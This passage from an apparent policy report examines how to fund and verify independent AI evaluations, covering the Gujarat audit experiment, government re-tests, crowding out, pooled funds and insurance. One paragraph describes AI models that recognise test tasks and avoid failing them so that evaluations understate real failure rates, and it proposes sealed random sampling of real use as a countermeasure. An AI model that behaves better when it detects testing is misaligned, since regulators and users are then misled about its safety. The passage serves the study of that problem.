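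Readings were also not significantly more likely to meet the legal limit. More accurate reports changed behaviour where plants expected the board to act on them, and most of the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases when its pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% when it was below one and a half times the limit.

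The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and re-tests alone would do little to stop lenient audits. If nobody re-tested, a plant could get around the fixed fee with a side payment. If the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit, a randomly assigned auditor still couldn't afford to do one properly.

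There is some weak evidence about the effects of the separate parts. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Auditors working in the old system also became more accurate after a surprise re-test at one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomised as the main experiment was, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the results.

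The experiment did not test disclosure, but it suggests that disclosure alone does not give a regulator reliable information. The board had always known that plants paid their auditors. It believed the audit reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement, and it reviewed them mostly as a formality. A regulator that learned of an AI evaluator's conflict of interest from a disclosure form could end up in the same position if it had no other source of information about the model.

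Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. According to 3ie (2019), which funds impact studies and supported this one, the board's leaders in 2012 approved random assignment, a set fee and re-tests by academic auditors, and introduced these changes in January 2015. 3ie doesn't list the bonus among the approved changes. J-PAL adds that software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator can influence who audits a particular plant.

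An AI regulator could copy the design of the Gujarat experiment more easily than it could reproduce the result. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, standard instruments and a legal limit for each pollutant, whereas a regulator of frontier AI would have a handful of developers and no agreed way to measure danger. Every re-test would also require access to an unreleased model. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could fade, for instance if the people doing the re-tests began to collude with the auditors.

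### When the re-test is no better than the first test

Suppose now that the government's re-tests, assumed perfect so far, are only as good as an honest evaluator's test and have the same blind spots. An honest test would have passed 2 of the 10 dangerous models that went to evaluators on contingent payment. Those evaluators passed 7, so 5 passed because of leniency, and a re-test would catch those 5. It would miss the other 2, as well as both of the dangerous models that passed under a flat fee. Even if the government re-tested all 83 models, 4 dangerous ones would pass both tests.

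Disclosure matters more in this case because every dangerous model that the re-test can catch is among the 45. Twenty aimed re-tests find 2.2 dangerous models on average, compared with 1.2 for 20 random ones. But if all evaluators were honest, spot checks of this quality would find nothing, and the regulator might take the agreement between the two tests as evidence that the models were safe.

Re-tests also produce false alarms. If the government's test wrongly fails 10% of safe models at random, re-testing the 38 flat-fee passes would contradict 3.6 correct reports on average while finding at most 2 dangerous models. A licensing body that punished every disagreement would mostly punish evaluators who were right. A better government test may also contradict an honest report, for example because it allows the model more tokens. The licensing body should therefore examine how both sides ran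 their tests before it penalizes anyone.

The government and the private evaluator also have to test the same version of a system. Developers update models and safeguards frequently, so a difference between two results may reflect a real change in the system. deVadoss proposes tying every claim about an AI system to a digital fingerprint of the exact version tested, including its prompts, tools and resource limits, so that the claim lapses if any of these change. A government could ask the evaluator to record such a fingerprint and then insist on testing the same version.

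A government may not get the access it needs to re-test a model, because developers decide in what form outsiders get access, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. A re-tester with less access than the first evaluator can hardly prove that evaluator wrong. If developers can also refuse access, they will probably refuse it for the models they are most worried about. A government that announces spot checks on 20% of models but gets access to only half of those it picks is checking 10%, which is below the 12.5% needed in the deterrence example. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a company provides only as much access as the rules require, because any more would raise its expected penalties.

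The hardest problem for a re-test is a model that can tell when it is being tested. In Gujarat, plants knew when the auditor was coming and could clean up for the day, but they didn't know when a re-test would happen. An AI model may recognise both the private evaluation and the re-test. deVadoss gives the failure rate in a test as p(1 − dε), where p is the share of real tasks the model fails, d is the share of test tasks it recognises, and ε is the share of its failures on those tasks that it avoids. If a model fails 10% of real tasks, recognises 80% of test tasks and avoids 90% of its failures on them, the test will show a failure rate of 2.8%. The government's re-test will show about the same rate, so the two results will agree even though both are too low.

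To remedy this, deVadoss proposes re-testing the system on real use. Before the system starts work, the auditor picks a random sample of its future tasks and seals the list cryptographically, so that nobody can see it or alter it later. The system can't detect which tasks were sampled, so it has no basis for behaving differently on them. Afterwards, the auditor opens the list and examines how those tasks went. The auditor can also use the sample to score the failure rate that the original evaluator predicted. On average, the score is best when the prediction matches the rate in real use. A government could use these scores to rank evaluators without running separate tests.

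The only trials so far use artificial data. The method also needs someone independent of the developer to judge the sampled tasks, because a developer that controlled the judging could corrupt the result. It suits common failures in a system that people already use, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. It would do little for a model that might help one user in ten million build a weapon. A random sample would almost certainly miss that user, and the regulator needs an answer before release.

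## Free-riding on other people's tests, and ways to pay for testing

When somebody finds a danger in an AI model, everyone the model could have harmed benefits, including people who paid nothing for the test. Each possible tester therefore has a reason to free-ride, which means spending less on testing because others will probably test and share the benefit. Crowding out is a fall in one party's testing caused by a rise in another's. A regulator may test less because developers pay for tests, a developer may spend less because a government tests its models for free, and governments may wait for one another to test.

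*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should treat frontier evaluation infrastructure as a public good and fund it like other scientific measurement. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep anyone from using. A published warning about a model fits this definition well, but the test behind it fits less well because it loses its value once developers can train models on its questions.

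### A regulator that relies on private tests

Let e be the chance that private testing catches a danger, and g the chance that government testing catches it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side does less when the other does more:

g = 0.6(1 − e)

e = 0.3(1 − g)

These rules follow from assuming that each improvement in testing costs more than the last. Suppose catching a danger is worth B to the regulator, and testing well enough to catch it with probability g costs kg²/2. A government test makes a difference only if the private tests have missed the danger, which happens with probability 1 − e. The regulator's net gain is then B(1 − e)g − kg²/2, which is largest at g = (B/k)(1 − e). The 0.6 is the value of B/k. The developer's figure is lower, at 0.3, because the developer would bear only part of the harm from a dangerous release.

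Substituting the second rule into the first gives g = 0.6(0.7 + 0.3g), so g is 0.51 and e is 0.15. If the two sides' mistakes are unrelated, the probability that both miss a danger is (1 − e)(1 − g), or 42%. The table compares this with alternatives.

| Situation | Private testing (e) | Government testing (g) | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private testing | 0 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Both sides adjust | 0.15 | 0.51 | 42% |
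| Law fixes government testing at 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 35% |
| Government's 0.6 becomes 0.8, both adjust | 0.08 | 0.74 | 24% |
| Government testing at 0.74, private testing stays at 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 22% |
| Government testing at 0.74, private testing rises with it | 0.22 | 0.74 | 20% |

In this example, private testing makes the public slightly less safe. The regulator would miss 40% of dangers on its own, but it cuts back so much in response to private testing that the two together miss 42%. The regulator saves 27% of its testing costs, which could be a sensible trade if it has a better use for the money. Private testing then saves public money but doesn't add a second layer of protection.

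A law that fixed government testing at 0.60 would keep much of that second layer. The developer would cut its own testing a little, to 0.12, and the share of missed dangers would fall to 35%. These figures depend on the assumed costs, and a regulator whose tests are very cheap might hardly cut back.

### A developer that relies on government tests

Suppose the government's tests become cheaper, so that its 0.6 rises to 0.8. Once both sides have adjusted, g is 0.74, e has fallen to 0.08, and the share of missed dangers has dropped from 42% to 24%. If the developer had kept e at 0.15 while g rose to 0.74, the share would have been 22%. Crowding out therefore reduces the improvement by about 2 percentage points out of a possible 19, which is a weak argument against better government testing. It has a larger effect on who pays for testing. Under the same cost formula, the developer now spends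 about 70% less, and taxpayers fund part of the work it used to do.

Nobody appears to have measured crowding out in AI testing. Developers' testing budgets are mostly secret, and a developer that cut its budget might have had other reasons, such as competition. Kalkar and colleagues describe companies that race each other to market and treat safety measures as a hindrance to release. To distinguish crowding out from competitive pressure, a researcher would want spending records for models that a government tested and for similar models that it didn't. A disclosure rule that covered every evaluation would provide some of those records.

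Government and private tests can also reinforce each other. Suppose that 20% of new models have a dangerous flaw, and that a flaw the government finds just before release costs the developer $50 million in delay. An early private test that catches half of these flaws, while they are still cheap to fix, saves the developer an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × g × $50 million, which is $2.6 million when g is 0.51 and $3.7 million when g is 0.74. Better government testing therefore gives the developer a reason to test more. If e rose in proportion to g, the two sides would miss only 20% of dangers, as in the last row of the table.

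Whether government testing crowds out private testing depends on what happens when the government finds a flaw. If it can delay the release or impose a fine, the developer wants to find the flaw first. If it tells the developer privately and charges nothing, the developer may as well leave the testing to the government. AISI can't delay a release, so it is probably more likely to crowd out private tests than a body with the EU AI Office's powers, although developers also dislike it when AISI publishes an embarrassing result.

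Shared tools are a less demanding way for one tester to help another. AISI makes its testing software, Inspect, publicly available, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits this with spreading evaluation capacity to countries that share no legal authority. A private evaluator or small institute that uses Inspect can spend its money on new tests instead of on software to run them.

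### What published budgets could change

If a disclosure rule revealed how much developers spend on outside testing, a regulator could respond by testing either more or less itself. Suppose private tests catch 15% of dangers but the regulator assumes they catch 30%. It sets g at 0.42, and 49% of dangers get past both private and government tests. If the regulator lowers its estimate to 15% after seeing the published budgets, it raises g to 0.51 and the share that gets through falls to 42%.

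Suppose instead that the regulator had assumed private tests catch only 5% of dangers. It would have set its own testing, g, at 0.57, and 37% of dangers would have got through. The same disclosure would lead it to cut g to 0.51, and 42% would get through. Disclosure makes the regulator's estimate more accurate in both cases, but it makes the public safer only in the first.

Spending is a poor measure of e, because a generous budget could pay for lenient tests or for testing ordinary business software. A finance ministry couldn't tell this from the total, and a minister looking for savings could ask why taxpayers should fund testing when their share is so small. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $2 billion in evaluation over five years, or $400 million a year, while AISI's annual funding is £66 million according to Brundage and colleagues. A budget figure is much safer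 to publish alongside the payment terms and a list of the dangers the tests were meant to uncover.

Researchers could at least study these reactions in a simulation. Dave and colleagues outline a version of their simulation in which a transparency mandate makes developers reveal some information they normally keep private, such as how they divide their research spending. They describe how the mandate would fit into the simulation but haven't worked it through.

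### Governments that wait for one another

Game theorists call the governments' problem a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a test by any one government would protect all of them, the protection is worth 1 to each, and the test costs 0.5. A government that tests gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for certain, while one that waits gets 1 if another government tests and 0 if none does.

Let n be the number of governments and q the chance that any given government waits. Waiting is worth 1 − qⁿ⁻¹ on average. If the governments can't coordinate and all behave alike, q settles at the value that makes testing and waiting worth the same, so qⁿ⁻¹ = 0.5. The chance that nobody tests is qⁿ.

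| Governments | Chance that each one tests | Chance that nobody tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |

A larger group makes a test less likely, even though more countries would benefit from it. Lower costs make a test much more likely: if it cost a tenth of its benefit to each government, the chance that none of the ten would test would fall from 46% to 8%. INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation, recommends that evaluators with limited resources start with light tests and go deeper only where they see a signal, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If governments shared the results of these light tests, at least one would probably run a first check on each model.

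A rota would do better still. If ten governments shared out 20 models, two each, each government would pay 2 × 0.5 = 1 and get protection worth 20, a net gain of 19. Without the rota, each would gain 0.5 per model on average, or 10 in total. Governments would also have some incentive to keep to the rota. One that skipped a turn would save 0.5 but lose protection worth 1, since nobody else would test that model.

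That changes when a test costs more than it is worth to any single country. If a test costs 2 and is worth 1 to each of ten governments, none will run it alone, even though it is worth 10 to them together. They would have to split the cost, and each would be tempted to leave its share to the others. A rota also works only if the government whose turn it is can get access to the model. In September 2026 the White House was able to interrupt Britain's access, regardless of how much Britain was willing to pay.

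### What the international network has shared

The closest thing to such a rota is a network of ten government institutes, founded in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) records that earlier in 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and to explore exchanging staff.

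The network has published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, the institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the language test, for example, Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform. Australia ran some tests itself in both 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the July one. The study found no record that Canada or Kenya ran a model in any of the three, though Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation.

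This looks a bit like free-riding, but it could equally be a sensible division of labour, and the records can't show whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles. The joint tests are also weak evidence on the volunteer's dilemma, which is about whether anyone would run a test at all, because these governments had already agreed to run the tests and were only dividing up the work.

A government that relies on other countries' tests may get a test that works worst for its own population, a drawback that the dilemma leaves out. In the test of AI agents, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where people speak Telugu and Hindi, isn't a member of the network. The Kenyan institute's staff know Kiswahili but had to use scoring tools that others had built.

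The US did not take part in the third joint test, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no later one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls the network's coordinating role increasingly nominal after the American withdrawal from joint testing. That seems a little harsh, since the US is still a member and the others still meet. In 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, which draws heavily on a document from the US standards agency NIST.

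The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance, *Best Practice*, covers automated tests of what a model can do, using existing test questions. It leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of AI agents, and how to interpret results, all of which a regulator also needs. Shared methods make it easier to compare two countries' scores, but they don't determine which country tests a new model or whether that country shares its results with the others.

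*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) suggests that countries start with joint evaluations and gradually explore mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's results. This would save money, but it would also officially permit free-riding. Suppose two governments each run a test that catches 50% of dangers, and the tests' errors are independent. Together they miss 25%. If one government accepts the other's result and runs no test of its own, both miss 50%. Even if they put both budgets into a single test, the cost formula used earlier implies that it would catch 71% and miss 29%. Mutual recognition makes more sense if the two tests would have missed the same dangers.

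Kalkar and colleagues give another reason for caution, arguing that a finding should not automatically carry over to another jurisdiction, group of users or way of using the system. Governments may also have to withhold the evidence behind a finding. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods, but would hold back dangerous details such as datasets on chemical or biological weapons. A country that receives only the conclusion has to trust the sender, much as a regulator has to trust a private evaluator who publishes only a summary. The receiving country would also want to know whether the sender's government had a commercial interest in the model.

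Political support for sharing is growing, at least in public statements. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement calling for mandatory testing before release and for countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation. Its 22 signatories did not include the US, China, Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The US and Britain have two of the most active testing institutes, so the signatories were partly asking for access to work that non-signatories do.

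In November a wider group of governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). The accompanying *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). A general promise to test doesn't by itself solve the volunteer's dilemma, because each party can still hope that another will test first. The parties would have to agree who tests which model, and by when.

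### Pooled funds

Other ways of paying for tests are meant to address both free-riding and leniency. They require developers to pay whether or not they want a test, and most let someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | New dependence | What the parties should still disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Fund administrator | Developers, under a fixed rule | Evaluators on the administrator, the fund on a few payers | Side payments, job offers, shares |
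| Evaluator assigned by the regulator | Regulator | Developer, at a set fee | Evaluators on the regulator's favour | Anything beyond the set fee |
| User fees | Nobody; the agency's own staff do the work | Developers | Agency on fee income | Each developer's share, and the terms of any private tests the agency relies on |
| Skilled-person review | Regulator or developer | Developer | Reviewer on whoever appoints it | Full payment terms, especially if the developer appoints |
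| Insurance | Insurer | Insurer, then the developer through its premium | Evaluator on the insurer | The contract, and the limits of the policy |

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit. The fund, run by an independent nonprofit, would choose and pay the assessors, who would have to rotate between companies.

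Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on testing frontier AI at the start of 2026, including those at government institutes. If 300 people cost $300,000 each per year, an invented figure, four contributions of $25 million would cover all of them. With so few skilled people to hire, the money might mainly raise their pay. The levy would also collect little from a developer that rents its computing from a cloud company, because that developer has little capital spending of its own.

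A voluntary fund also invites free-riding. Suppose each dollar in the fund is worth 40 cents to each of five developers because it raises public trust in AI. The five together gain $2, but the developer that pays the dollar loses 60 cents. All five want a well-funded scheme, but each would prefer that the other four pay for it. The trust that pays for Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, has a related weakness. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put in at the start, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board depends on Meta to top the trust up.

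Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make the fund compulsory. Their main model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises US auditors and collects fees that listed companies must pay by law. Under their plan, developers pay in advance. A fund administrator invites evaluators to submit detailed plans, rejects those that aren't technically good enough, compares the costs of the rest, and assigns the work. A developer may object to an evaluator that has a conflict of interest or lacks the skills, but it can't choose a replacement. The administrator pays the evaluator for reaching agreed milestones, whatever the results.

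The plan also sets money aside for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block. These tests would help a regulator that can't afford spot checks of its own. Another part of the fund would pay for training and shared methods, which could ease the shortage of skilled people.

Evaluators would need to please the administrator instead of developers. An administrator that disliked controversy could quietly favour evaluators who rarely cause any, and evaluators would have few other customers. Kalkar and colleagues try to limit this with a separate committee that decides on assignments, fixed terms for its members, and public audits of the accounts. With only a handful of developers paying, the fund would also need reserves in case one refused to pay or went bankrupt.

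A fund changes what a disclosure form needs to cover. A regulator no longer learns much from the fee, because the developer has no say in it. But an evaluator could still own shares in the developer or hope for a job there, and a developer that can't choose its evaluator has more reason to offer it benefits outside the fee.

### Assigned evaluators, user fees and reviews on demand

A regulator can also assign evaluators without pooling any money, by having each developer pay its assigned evaluator a set fee. The pollution audits in Gujarat combined random assignment with a central pool and re-tests, so they can't show how well assignment would work alone.

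Random assignment protects evaluators from pressure by both the regulator and the developer, since neither can reward them with more work. It is less practical for frontier AI because evaluators specialize, and an expert on biological weapons can't replace a team that tests hacking. If the regulator chooses evaluators itself, they have a reason to report what it wants to hear. It might want alarming results when it is seeking a larger budget, for example, or reassuring ones after approving a model that later embarrassed it. A regulator that chooses evaluators this way should publish its reasons for each choice.

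User fees pay for the government's own work. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, as Kalkar and colleagues explain, but the companies still run and pay for the trials. An AI agency funded the same way would have more staff to read private evaluations. It would still depend on evidence that developers had paid for, so it would need to know the payment terms. It could also use the fees to run its own tests.

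The drug agency can spread its fees over a whole industry, whereas an AI agency would have only a few large payers. If three developers each supplied a third of a $60 million budget, losing one would cost the agency $20 million. A fee for each release would also give the agency a reason to welcome more releases, which a fixed yearly fee would avoid. Neither fee would stop government tests from crowding out those that developers buy, because a developer that has already paid for a government test has even less reason to buy its own. A charge for dangers that the developer's tests missed and the government's caught would address this more directly, though the developer and the agency would argue about what counted as a danger.

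Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, can require a firm to undergo an independent review by a "skilled person". Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays either way. A similar power for AI would let a regulator with few testers order a deep examination of a worrying model without paying for it.

Such reviews work only when the regulator already has a reason for suspicion, so they can't replace routine testing. A bonus clause in a contract could be one such reason. A regulator that pays nothing for a review might also order too many. Kalkar and colleagues propose that someone independent approve each review's scope and budget. If the developer appoints the reviewer, most of the original conflict of interest returns, and the regulator again needs the full payment terms.

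### Insurers and donors

Insurers are good candidates to pay for testing because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues call them "natural principals for auditing services", meaning clients who want the auditor to get the answer right. There is a precedent for combining insurance with inspection. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association grew into the TÜV inspection organisations.

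Boilers explode often enough for insurers to estimate the odds, and one explosion seldom causes another. AI could cause much larger losses, and an insurer considers only the losses it has to cover. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50 billion in harm, and the developer's policy pays out at most $1 billion. The expected loss is $50 million for society but only $1 million for the insurer. If a $5 million test removed the risk, the insurer would expect to lose money by paying for it, even though the test would be well worth its cost to society.

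Koivula and Tlaie accept that the global scale of AI risk makes insurance difficult, and want laws that make clear who is liable for harm. Insurers also compete for customers, so an insurer might prefer a quick, cheap evaluator that doesn't annoy a large client, and the insurer would have no reason to share the results with a regulator or other insurers. A disclosure rule should therefore cover the insurer's contract with the evaluator and the maximum payout.

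Brundage and colleagues mention two further possibilities, payments from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work and levies run by an industry body.

Philanthropy already pays for much independent testing, but it isn't free of these problems. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, and describes close ties to the AI industry through wealthy donors, their foundations and people who move between the two. For example, the head of one member organisation advised OpenAI on policy and later directed the AI programme at a philanthropic foundation.

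Bak-Coleman's post shows that connections exist but not that they biased any findings, and in such a small field it would be hard to hire anyone without a connection. The AI Evaluator Forum's own *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is also fairly strict about ties to developers. It rules out payment that depends on findings and states that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with frontier AI companies and should disclose its conflicts of interest.

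Bak-Coleman's more useful criticism is about what the Forum's AEF-1 standard leaves out. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Suppose a foundation gives an evaluator $5 million a year, and the foundation's donor owns $500 million of shares in a developer that the evaluator tests. The evaluator can truthfully report that it takes no money from AI companies, but a finding that cut the developer's value by 1% would cost the donor $5 million, as much as the annual grant.
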